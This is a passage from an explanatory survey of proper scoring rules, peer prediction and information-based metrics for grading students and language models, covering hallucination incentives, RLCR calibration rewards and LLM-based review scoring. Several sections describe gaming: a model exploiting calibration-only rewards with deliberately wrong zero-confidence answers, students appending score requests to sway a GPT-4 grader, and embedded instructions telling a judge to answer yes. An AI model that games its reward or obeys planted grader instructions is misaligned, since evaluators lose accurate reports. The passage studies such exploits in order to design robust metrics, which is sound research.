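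Most of the peer prediction methods did much worse, and only two generally beat a crude rule that awards a point for exact agreement with another grader. Without major changes to the set-up, one method with strong theoretical properties would have given every student zero reward. Data from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University were noisier, but the same five methods, including the simple baseline and the crude rule, performed best.

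The simple baseline had the opposite weakness. In classes of 100, Burrell and Schoenebeck switched one honest student at a time to a strategy and recorded the change in that student's rank. The baseline rewarded hedging, so a student who thought a submission deserved a 3, in a class with an average of 7, ranked higher by reporting 5. Under every method in the comparison except one, a student whose classmates mostly gave everyone a 10 improved their rank by doing the same.

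That exception weakens the case for an unavoidable trade-off. It combined a peer prediction method with a statistical model that estimates how lenient and how reliable each grader is. Its rewards reflected accuracy better than those of most other peer prediction methods, and none of the six strategies tested brought any real gain on average. The simulation may have favoured it, since the statistical model resembled, but was not identical to, the process that generated the simulated grades. Burrell and Schoenebeck also chose the six strategies in advance and kept them simple, and the simulated students did not search for better ones.

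## Scoring rules that make honest answers pay

Under Burrell and Schoenebeck's simple baseline, a student who thought a submission deserved a 3 could gain by reporting a 5. A *proper scoring rule* removes that incentive. It compares a stated belief with the truth once the truth is known, and its formula guarantees that nobody can expect to score higher by misstating their belief.

### Why squared error rewards honesty

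Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $r$. Let $a$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A rule $S(r,a)$ is proper if, for every belief $p$ and every report $r$,

$$p\,S(p,1)+(1-p)\,S(p,0)\;\ge\;p\,S(r,1)+(1-p)\,S(r,0)$$

The left side is the forecaster's expected score for reporting honestly, and the right side is the expected score for reporting $r$. The rule is *strictly* proper if the honest report is the only best report.

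Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. One is to start from 1 and subtract the distance between the report and the outcome. A forecaster with a belief of 0.7 then expects $0.3+0.4r$, which rises all the way to $r=1$. Subtracting the square of the distance solves the problem:

| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | One minus absolute error | One minus squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
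| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The squared error is the *Brier score*, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. The proof that it is proper takes one line of algebra. The expected score is

$$1-\left[p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2\right]=1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2$$

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when $r=p$ and lowers the score otherwise. The middle term depends on how much the forecaster knows. An honest forecaster has an expected score of 0.75 with a belief of 0.5 and 1 when certain, so the rule also rewards knowledge.

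The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It has no lower limit, and a forecaster who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens gets a score of negative infinity.

### Why models guess

Most benchmarks for language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model's beliefs. Abstaining always scores zero, while an answer with any chance of being right has a positive expected score. A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different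 wrong dates in three attempts.

They also examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

The incentive to guess can affect how models rank. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026; the later version, in *Nature*) cites results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

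The proof shows that the incentive exists, but not how many false statements result from it. Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to the earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage. They argue that grading gives developers little reason to remove these errors later, because a model that answers "I don't know" drops in the rankings.

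Researchers disagree about whether such errors are avoidable. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) offer proofs that every language model must hallucinate on some questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, calls hallucinations avoidable because a model can abstain. The conflict comes mostly from different assumptions about which responses a model may give. In one of the proofs by Mohsin and colleagues, the model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a given computer program will ever stop. A model that must answer will sometimes be wrong, but this is no reason to reward it for guessing when it could abstain.

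### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school examinations. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model that believes its answer is right with probability $p$ expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version gives it as 3.) A model with a belief of 0.8 should answer, since its expected score is $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$. With a belief of 0.6, its expected score is $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$, so it should abstain. At $t=0.9$ a wrong answer loses 9 points, and at $t=0$ the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

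Penalties for errors are common in research on hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add that evaluators should state the penalty in the question, an approach they call an *open rubric*. Otherwise, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses each score best under some penalty, and their ranking depends on a penalty that neither could take into account. When the question includes the penalty, a single model can score best whatever the penalty is, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

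An experiment on SimpleQA tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. Under ordinary grading, this precaution reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer focused on accuracy would have rejected it. With open rubrics, it raised every model's score at each of the four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). At zero penalty, the models never abstained and instead used the second attempt to pick the better answer.

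Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, even though the questions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Stating a proper rule therefore does not ensure that a model follows it. The model must also estimate fairly accurately how likely it is to be right, and use that estimate to decide whether to answer.

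One objection is that no single penalty suits all uses. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, whereas an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that a clearly stated penalty is useful even if the number is arbitrary. Their rule works less well for a biography than for a question about someone's birthday, because a biography can contain thirty true claims and two false ones, and the rule has only three categories for the whole text.

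The threshold rule also records only whether a model's confidence is above or below $t$. A model that is 80 per cent sure and one that is 99 per cent sure both answer, and their responses don't show which is more confident.

### Calibration rewards

A model that states its confidence as a number gives more information. It is *calibrated* if, among the answers to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8, about 80 per cent are right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a=1$ for a right answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, its reward is

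$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. The Brier score is proper, so stating the true probability $p$ of being right maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p^2$.

The RLCR reward is an average of threshold rules. The threshold rule can be rescaled so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, and a model with confidence $q$ answers whenever $q$ exceeds $t$. Averaging the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives the RLCR reward, which is $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one.

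A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues point out that two earlier training methods rewarded calibration alone and could be gamed this way. Under RLCR, this trick earns 0, while an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average if the model states that probability honestly. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its probability honestly.

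The proof requires a limit on the calibration penalty. Let $L(q,a)$ be the penalty at confidence $q$, where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns $\lambda$ points, $L(q,1)-L(q,0)$ must never exceed $\lambda$. For the Brier score this difference is $1-2q$, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score it grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. Suppose a developer used the logarithmic score with natural logarithms and gave one point for a correct answer. A model with a 50 per cent chance of being right would score −0.19 on average for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. The deliberately wrong answer would score higher on average whenever the model's chance of being right was below about 65 per cent. Two strictly proper rules can therefore create opposite incentives when combined with a reward for correctness.

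In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires the model to combine facts from several paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions the researchers removed one or both of the essential paragraphs. They tested the models on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, so a score of zero is perfect.

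| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration gap, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration gap, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong reward produced a calibration gap of 0.37, equal to the model's error rate, as would happen if its confidence were 100 per cent on every question. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR almost closed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On mathematics problems, accuracy was again nearly equal (72.9 per cent with the right-or-wrong reward and 72.7 per cent with RLCR), but the gap was 0.10 with RLCR, compared with 0.26.

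The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary training, which didn't require the model to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. This reduced the gap to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks, so RLCR's advantage over a good alternative is modest, though RLCR needs only one model. They also found that most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving the ordinary model that instruction reduced its gap only from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it from the RLCR model raised the gap to 0.09.

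A gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. On those tasks, the RLCR model's confidences in incompatible answers also tended to add up to more than 1. A variant first trained on written analyses of uncertainty was better calibrated after the mathematics training, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8 per cent, below the untrained model's 47.8 per cent.

### From numbers to text

RLCR needs an answer that is either right or wrong, and a written review has no single answer to check. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, get around this by turning a text into a list of small judgments. Their method, ElicitationGPT, scores students' reviews of one another's homework against the instructor's reviews of the same work:

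1. A language model reads all the instructor's reviews for one assignment and extracts a list of points, such as "the base case is correct".
2. It goes through each instructor review and records whether the instructor agrees or disagrees with each point. The share of submissions for which the instructor agrees becomes the *prior*, the belief of someone who knows the assignment but has not read the submission.
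3. It reads the student's review and records "agree", "disagree" or "not mentioned" for each point.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's list with the instructor's, treating "not mentioned" as a report of the prior. An average over the points gives the final score.

The language model only summarises and answers questions about what a text contains. A fixed formula computes the score, so the model never judges how good the review is.

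The formula is a *V-shaped* rule, so named because the expected score of an honest student forms a V, with its lowest point at the prior. Suppose only 20 per cent of submissions have a correct running-time analysis. The rule then gives these scores:

| Student's review | Instructor calls the analysis correct | Instructor calls it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it correct | 1 | 0.375 |
| Does not mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
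| Calls it wrong | 0 | 0.625 |

Wu and Hartline's formula, as printed, swaps the two scores for incorrect reports, so the values here follow the version in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A student who has not read the submission and calls the analysis wrong, as it usually is, expects $0.8\times0.625=0.5$. Calling it correct or saying nothing also yields 0.5 on average. A student who knows the answer expects 0.7. A student earns the most for identifying the rare correct analysis, because an uninformed student would seldom have risked that claim.

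Wu and Hartline prove that if the language model reads perfectly, and students either know a point for certain or know only the prior, the best review is an accurate one. They also prove that even if the language model makes mistakes, a student who has not looked at the submission cannot expect more than the score for "I don't know", whatever the student writes. This is because the language model turns any fixed text, even one designed to confuse it, into some list of judgments. The student wrote the text without knowing which submission it would be paired with, and under a proper rule no such list beats the prior on average.

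The assumption about what students know matters. A student who has read the submission might think the analysis has a 30 per cent chance of being correct, compared with the usual 20. Calling it correct then yields an expected score of $0.3\times1+0.7\times0.375$, or about 0.56, and silence yields 0.5, so the rule rewards the student for asserting something they think is probably false. Wu and Hartline consider their assumption reasonable for homework, where reviewers usually back up a point with evidence or leave it out. It would be much less reasonable for forecasts or medical opinions.

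They tested four versions of the method with GPT-4 on three university courses, ranking students by their average score. The most consistent version scored only the two topics with the most points, which removed easy remarks about length or typos.

| Course | ElicitationGPT and instructor's scores | GPT-4 asked directly and instructor's scores | ElicitationGPT and course grades | Instructor's scores and course grades |
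|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Algorithms 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Mechanism design | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The figures are Spearman correlations. Scores requested directly from GPT-4 matched the instructor's better in both algorithms courses, but they were easy to manipulate. Adding a request for a slightly higher score to the end of a student's review raised the result by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt warned of such tricks.

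ElicitationGPT predicted students' overall grades better than the instructor's own scores for the reviews did. Wu and Hartline take this as a sign that its scores are less noisy, which is plausible, especially as the grades include marks for reviewing. But the courses had only 23, 24 and 12 students. With 23 students, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to over 0.8. The best version also stands out partly because there were four to choose from. In the second algorithms course, the other three versions had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.42 with the instructor's scores.

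### The proper rule closest to human scores

Infinitely many scoring rules are proper, and Wu and Hartline chose theirs without looking at how instructors mark. Lu and colleagues instead search among proper rules for the one whose scores are closest to the instructor's. This is the most direct attempt so far to give one metric both statistical and strategic alignment.

For each point on the list, a rule needs six numbers, one for every combination of the student's report (agree, disagree or not mentioned) and the truth (agree or disagree). Properness requires that a student who knows the truth does at least as well by reporting it as by any other report, and that a student who knows only the prior does at least as well by leaving the point out. Within those limits, Lu and colleagues choose the numbers that minimise the average squared difference between the total score and the instructor's.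 The problem is convex, so a computer can improve the numbers step by step without getting stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Each assignment gets its own rule, which shows what the instructor cares about. In an assignment on comparing the growth of functions, the score under the fitted rule depended heavily on students' judgments about whether the logic was correct, but barely changed with what they reported on points such as "submission well-structured". The limits also prevent the search from copying some human faults. If an instructor gave higher marks to padded reviews, the fitted rule could not reward padding that left the list of judgments unchanged.

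Lu and colleagues used 516 reviews from the two algorithms courses, with Gemini 2.5 models as readers:

| Method | Squared error | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted proper rule | 1.73 | 0.717 | 0.622 |
| Same score for every review | 3.74 | – | – |
| ElicitationGPT, averaged | 9.54 | 0.294 | 0.301 |

The instructor marked reviews from 0 to 10, so a squared error of 1.73 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.3 points. The correlation with the instructor's scores is 0.717, compared with 0.554 for an LLM judge. ElicitationGPT does much worse here than in Wu and Hartline's tests, mainly because Lu and colleagues compare individual reviews rather than each student's average over a course. Its squared error is also high because nobody had fitted its scores to the instructor's scale.

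The search could easily overfit, because it adjusts six numbers for every point on an assignment's list and has only about 23 reviews per assignment (516 reviews across 22 assignments). Lu and colleagues also report that a straight line predicting the instructor's scores from the fitted ones is almost the identity line, but least-squares fitting tends to produce that result on the data used for the fit. Accuracy on new reviews of the same assignment would be much stronger evidence. The comparison with the LLM judge is also uneven, because the judge was not fitted to this instructor's scores.

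Still, the result suggests that a metric can create good incentives without losing agreement with people, because some rules that satisfy the limits are far closer to human marks than the standard ones.

### Which truth the score depends on

All these methods need a ground truth to compare reports with. RLCR uses an answer key, and ElicitationGPT uses an instructor's reviews. Where neither exists, a designer has to compare answers with one another.

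Under a proper scoring rule, a respondent does best to report an honest belief about whatever the report is scored against. In ElicitationGPT, that is the instructor's review, so a student who is sure that a proof is correct, but knows that the instructor always marks down its style of argument, does best to call it wrong. Grading errors have a similar effect under the threshold rule. Kalai and colleagues note that several benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes accept wrong answers. If a grader accepts every correct answer and one in five wrong ones, a model facing a threshold of 0.75 should answer whenever its confidence that the answer is correct exceeds about 0.69. The rule is still proper for the probability that the grader will accept the answer, which is higher than the probability that the answer is correct.

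Mistakes in reading the student's text are harder to deal with. Lu and colleagues state that ElicitationGPT stays proper as long as the language model misreads a given text on a given point less than half the time, because random misreadings then weaken the reward for honesty without reversing it. But Wu and Hartline ran GPT-4 with almost no randomness, so it would read the same text the same way nearly every time. The condition then comes close to requiring no misreadings at all. A student who has read the submission could raise their score by finding a phrasing that the model consistently misreads, and the guarantee for students who have not read the submission does not prevent this. The scoring therefore depends heavily on how accurately the model reads. When Wu and Hartline replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the correlation with the instructor's scores fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in one algorithms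 course and to 0.11 in the other.

### Paying for effort as well as honesty

A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they know, but it may give them little reason to learn more. For example, the Brier reward is still strictly proper after it is multiplied by 0.01 and increased by 0.99, but a student who starts with a belief of 0.5 would then gain only 0.0025 points by learning the truth. A student who dislikes reading would probably skip it and honestly report 0.5.

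Researchers have responded by looking for the proper rule that rewards effort most. Wu and Hartline took the V-shaped rule from a 2022 paper by Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu. That paper showed that the rule rewards effort most among proper rules with scores between 0 and 1, when a person either does the work or does not. With a prior of 0.5, learning the truth raises the expected score by 0.5 under the V-shaped rule and by 0.25 under the Brier rule. Both gains shrink when the prior is more lopsided, because an uninformed person can already guess the answer more reliably. At a prior of 0.2, the gain is 0.20 under the V-shaped rule and 0.16 under the Brier rule.

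Reviews with many points create a further problem, because averaging the score over all of them shrinks the reward for learning about any one. Suppose a review covers ten points, each with a prior of 0.5, and an hour's reading settles one of them. If the score is the average over all ten, the hour adds 0.05. Li and colleagues propose scoring only the point on which the person expects to do best, so that the same hour adds 0.5. Answering honestly is still the best strategy, since the person gains nothing by steering the choice to a point they know less about.

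But scores based on a single point are noisy, and instructors do not mark that way. When Wu and Hartline applied this rule to the numerical grades that students gave one another, its scores correlated with the instructor's at 0.44 and 0.49 in the two algorithms courses, compared with 0.84 and 0.72 for an average of Brier-type scores. For written reviews, they also tried a compromise that picks the best-known point within each topic and then averages over topics. It matched the instructor about as well as plain averaging in two courses and less well in the third (0.58 against 0.69). All these tests used existing student reviews, so they could not show whether any of the rules would make students read more carefully.

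The shape of a scoring rule determines which improvements it rewards during training. Under the threshold rule with $t=0.75$, a model that raises its chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.7 gains nothing, because it should abstain in both cases. RLCR rewards every improvement, but it rewards the same increase more when the model is already likely to be right. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Right-or-wrong grading adds 0.10 in either case. RLCR therefore gives a model less incentive to improve on the questions it is least likely to get right, although this did little harm to overall accuracy in the experiments of Damani and colleagues.

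## Metrics built on shared information

A new research paper has no answer key and often no trusted review. But several reviewers have usually read it independently, and if they read it carefully, one review should help predict what another contains. Some text metrics use this link to score a candidate by how much information it gives about a reference, even if the reference is no better than the candidate.

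### Predicting a peer's report

Peer prediction, the family of methods that Burrell and Schoenebeck tested on simulated student graders, goes back to a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. In their version, a person reports a private judgment, such as "good" or "bad". The designer already knows how often people's judgments of the same thing agree, and uses this to turn the report into a forecast of what a peer will report. A proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic rule, then rewards the first person for the accuracy of the forecast.

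Suppose two diners visit each restaurant. Both like it 75% of the time, both dislike it 5% of the time, and they disagree 20% of the time. A diner who disliked the meal expects the other to have liked it with probability 10/15, or 0.67. If the designer rewarded agreement, this diner would do best to lie. Peer prediction instead treats a report of "bad" as a forecast that the peer will say "good" with probability 0.67, which matches the diner's belief, and a report of "good" as a forecast of 0.88. The diner therefore expects a higher log score from telling the truth (−0.64) than from lying (−0.80).

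Honesty is only sure to be the best strategy if the peer is honest too. If all diners always said "good", each would score −0.13, which is better than the average of −0.40 when everybody is honest, and no single diner could raise their score by answering differently.

The designer must also know beforehand how people's judgments are related. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to avoid this requirement. The designer can estimate the relation from many similar tasks, or ask people to predict one another's answers as well as give their own. Both methods work for ratings and multiple-choice questions, but not for free text, which has far too many possible answers.

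### Mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, deal with collusion by paying each person the mutual information between their report and a peer's. Let $X$ be the candidate and $Y$ the reference, both of which vary from task to task. For each pair of texts, compare how often they occur together with how often they would if they came from unrelated tasks:

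$$r(x,y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

A ratio of 1 for every pair means that the candidate reveals nothing about the reference. The *f-mutual information* measures how far the ratios depart from 1:

$$I_f(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,p(y)\,f\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is any convex function with $f(1)=0$. Taking $f(t)=t\ln t$ gives Shannon's mutual information, which has no fixed upper limit and is measured here in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Taking $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ gives total-variation mutual information, which lies between 0 and 1.

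Suppose two reviewers each call a paper sound or flawed. Of 100 papers, both call 40 sound, both call 40 flawed, and they disagree on 20, 10 each way. If the verdicts were unrelated, each of the four combinations would occur 25 times, so $r$ is 1.6 where the reviewers agree and 0.4 where they disagree. The total-variation information is 0.3 and the Shannon information is 0.19 nats. If the reviewers colluded to call every paper sound, they would always agree, but $r$ would be 1 and the information zero, so they would score zero.

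Under this payment rule, honest reporting maximises a person's expected payment whatever the others do. Kong and Schoenebeck also prove that when an honest person starts to misreport, nobody's expected payment rises. Someone who does no work and reports something unrelated to the task has an expected payment of zero. Computing the payment exactly requires the full joint distribution of everyone's judgments, so Kong and Schoenebeck estimate it from a large number of similar questions.

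### Why reworking an answer cannot add information

The guarantee of honesty comes from the *data-processing inequality*. Let $X'$ be a reworked version of $X$, made by any procedure, random or not, that has no further access to the task or the reference. Then

$$I_f(X';Y)\le I_f(X;Y)$$

The proof is short. Each reworked text $x'$ may have come from several originals, and its ratio is the average of theirs, weighted by how likely each original is:

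$$r'(x',y)=\sum_x p(x\mid x')\,r(x,y)$$

Averaging brings the ratios closer together. Because $f$ is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values, and summing this bound over all pairs of texts gives the inequality.

Suppose one reviewer in the example reports the opposite of their real verdict at random one time in four. Three quarters of that reviewer's "sound" reports now come from a real verdict of "sound", so the ratio for two "sound" reports falls from 1.6 to $0.75\times1.6+0.25\times0.4=1.3$. The total-variation information falls from 0.3 to 0.15.

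The inequality does not stop a reviewer from raising the shared information by going back to the paper and finding another flaw, and a good metric should allow this. But a reviewer who obtains the reference can also raise the shared information by copying, so the designer has to keep references secret. The inequality holds for averages over many tasks, so a reworked review of a single paper may still score higher by luck.

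The metrics also require the candidate and the reference to be connected only through the task. If the same language model wrote both, they may contain the same mistakes about the paper, and the metrics would count those mistakes as shared information.

### The guarantee for an estimated score

Nobody can compute the mutual information of real reviews, since almost every review is unique. A metric produces an estimate $S$ instead. Xu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, derive a guarantee for any such estimate. Suppose the average score differs from the true information by at most $\varepsilon$, both for the original texts and for every manipulation $\sigma$ in some class. Then

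$$\mathbb E[S(\sigma(X),Y)]\le I_f(\sigma(X);Y)+\varepsilon\le I_f(X;Y)+\varepsilon\le \mathbb E[S(X,Y)]+2\varepsilon$$

By the data-processing inequality, a manipulation cannot increase the true information, so it can raise the average score by at most twice the estimation error. If the error is 0.05, a manipulation can raise the average score by at most 0.10, and one that destroys more than 0.10 of the true information lowers it.

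The assumption is demanding because $\varepsilon$ is the largest error over all the manipulations in the class, which can be much larger than the typical error. Language models learn mostly from ordinary text, so an estimate may be accurate for real reviews but far off for a review full of strange formatting, repeated phrases or instructions to the grader. Xu and colleagues accept that the error may be large for such texts and regard experiments as essential.

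The bound can also be too pessimistic. If a metric underestimates the information in every text by the same amount, $\varepsilon$ is large but the errors cancel when texts are compared. Manipulating a text raises its score only if the metric overrates the manipulated version more than the original, and the size of that difference depends on how the metric estimates information.

### Scores from a model's probabilities

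The generative peer prediction mechanism, or GPPM, uses a language model to supply the forecast that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's designer had to calculate from prior knowledge. Lu and colleagues put the candidate review in the model's prompt and ask it to write a second review of the same paper. A program then computes how probable the model finds each successive token of the reference. The score is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities:

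$$\mathrm{GPPM}(x,y)=\log \Pr\nolimits_{\mathrm{LLM}}(y\mid x)$$

A review that only identifies the topic as machine learning still makes words like "training" and "loss function" more probable in the reference. A review that criticises a particular proof also makes that criticism more probable there, so careful reading can earn a higher score.

Lu and colleagues prove that if the other reviewer is careful and honest, a reviewer can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by being dishonest or lazy. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the average log score lost because the model's forecast differs from the true distribution of references. The proof relies on the model's accuracy only for careful, honest reviews. Because the log score is proper, no text can produce a forecast that scores better on average than the best forecast possible from what the reviewer knows.

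Ordinary reviews may therefore be the larger problem, because small errors accumulate over a long text. If the model loses 0.05 nats on each token, it loses 25 nats over a 500-token reference. A rewrite that adds no information to a review may still recover some of this loss by making the review's content easier for the model to use.

The theory also covers effort. Suppose that skimming a paper takes one hour and yields 4 nats of information about the other review, while careful reading takes three hours and yields 8. The extra two hours add 4 nats, so the payment per nat must be worth at least half an hour of work. That rate also makes careful reading better than doing nothing. At this rate, an error of 2 nats in the model would be worth an hour of work, so a designer who has to pay a higher rate needs a more accurate model.

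Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities they assign to a given text. For these, Lu and colleagues offer a version in which the model splits the reference into separate judgments and rates each from −3 (the candidate strongly contradicts it) to 3 (the candidate strongly supports it). They sum the ratings to get the score, treating each as a change in log-probability, but note that this estimate is not accurate in general. The argument from properness does not cover this version, so an odd text could score well because of a mistake in the ratings.

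GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, adapts GPPM for comparing language models. Xu and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, subtract the log-probability of the reference without the candidate from its log-probability with the candidate:

$$\mathrm{GEM}(x,y)=\log \Pr\nolimits_{\mathrm{LLM}}(y\mid x)-\log \Pr\nolimits_{\mathrm{LLM}}(y)$$

Suppose one candidate raises the log-probability of a short reference from −200 to −180, and another raises that of a long reference from −430 to −400. GPPM scores the first candidate higher because its reference was easier to predict. GEM subtracts the starting log-probability, so it gives the first candidate 20 and the second 30. The subtraction doesn't change a writer's incentives, because the candidate can't affect the starting value, but it makes scores from different tasks easier to compare.

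GEM can rank candidates even if the references are mediocre. Given enough tasks, a candidate whose reviews are equivalent to noisy copies of another's will not have a higher average GEM score than the other, apart from estimation error. This result does not determine how two candidates rank when each notices things the other misses.

Style can distort both metrics. Without a candidate in the prompt, the model may assign a low probability to the formal tone that all the references share. A candidate written in that tone makes every reference more probable, and the metric counts the increase as information. True mutual information does not include this increase, because a style common to all references carries no information about any particular paper. Lu and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite the candidate and the reference in a standard format before scoring them, and GEM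 does the same. This removes stylistic differences and some superficial content but may also remove useful detail, so Lu and colleagues recommend adapting the rewriting to each task.

### Scores from yes-or-no questions

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) proposes TVD-MI, a metric that needs no probabilities from the model. It is named after total variation distance and mutual information. A language model reads pairs of texts, some matched (from the same source) and some unrelated, and answers whether each pair shares a source. The score is the share of matched pairs to which the model answers yes, plus the share of unrelated pairs to which it answers no, minus 1. A model that judges 90 per cent of matched pairs and 85 per cent of unrelated pairs correctly gives a score of 0.75. One that always answers yes gives $1+0-1=0$.

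A yes-or-no answer is enough because total-variation information depends on how well the best possible judge could separate matched from unrelated pairs, and that judge only has to decide whether $r$ is above or below 1. A less capable judge gives a lower average score, so the average cannot exceed the true information, however odd the candidate is. For example, if a candidate contains an instruction to answer yes to every question and the model follows the instruction, it answers yes for unrelated pairs as well, and the score is zero.

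Robertson and Koyejo also treat the overseer, the model that compares the texts, as a participant whose reward depends on the scores. No judgments can raise the expected score above the true amount of shared information, so the overseer does best by judging accurately.

This upper limit offers little protection when the true information is close to 1, as it probably is for detailed texts. A review that names the paper's method and dataset usually identifies the paper, even with half its sentences removed. A perfect judge would then score the complete and shortened reviews almost the same. TVD-MI may therefore measure whether a review is recognisable more than whether it is complete.

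The statement-level metric that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2026 replaces the single question with several smaller ones:

1. A language model splits the reference into separate statements, and does the same with references from other tasks of the same kind.
2. For each statement, a language model decides whether the candidate supports it.
3. The score is the share of matched statements that the candidate supports, minus the share of unrelated statements that it supports.

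Suppose the matched reference and one unrelated reference contain four statements each. A candidate supports three statements in the matched reference and none in the unrelated one. Its author then adds generic praise, such as "the paper is clearly written", which matches one more statement in each:

| Candidate | Matched statements supported | Unrelated statements supported | Plain overlap | Statement-level score |
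|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| With generic praise | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The praise raises plain overlap by 0.25 but leaves the statement-level score unchanged, because the gain on the matched reference equals the loss on the unrelated one. In a single comparison, the praise may match one reference and not the other, but these effects cancel on average if the author adds the same praise to every review. Praising only the papers that deserve it would convey information and could raise the score.

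The choice of unrelated references affects which remarks earn credit. If a metric compared reviews of machine-learning papers with reviews of cookery books, the remark "the experiments use too few datasets" would earn credit on almost any paper. Xu and colleagues take unrelated references from the same class or topic where the dataset has such groups, and average over four references to reduce the effect of chance.

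Separate statements allow for degrees, unlike the question about a shared source, because a review that loses half its facts will usually support fewer statements. But the average support for statements is not the best possible estimate of total-variation information, so the data-processing inequality does not apply to it exactly. If the true information is close to 1 and a review scores 0.75, a rewrite that spells out points the original only implied could raise the score. The metric also splits only the references into statements, so a false claim about the paper may not lower the score if no reference addresses its subject.

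### Four design choices

Xu and colleagues describe these metrics by four choices: the measure of information, the method of estimating it, the unit of text and the source of the predictions.

| Metric | Information | Estimate | Unit of text | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPPM, judgment version | Shannon | Direct | Statement | Model rates support from −3 to 3 |
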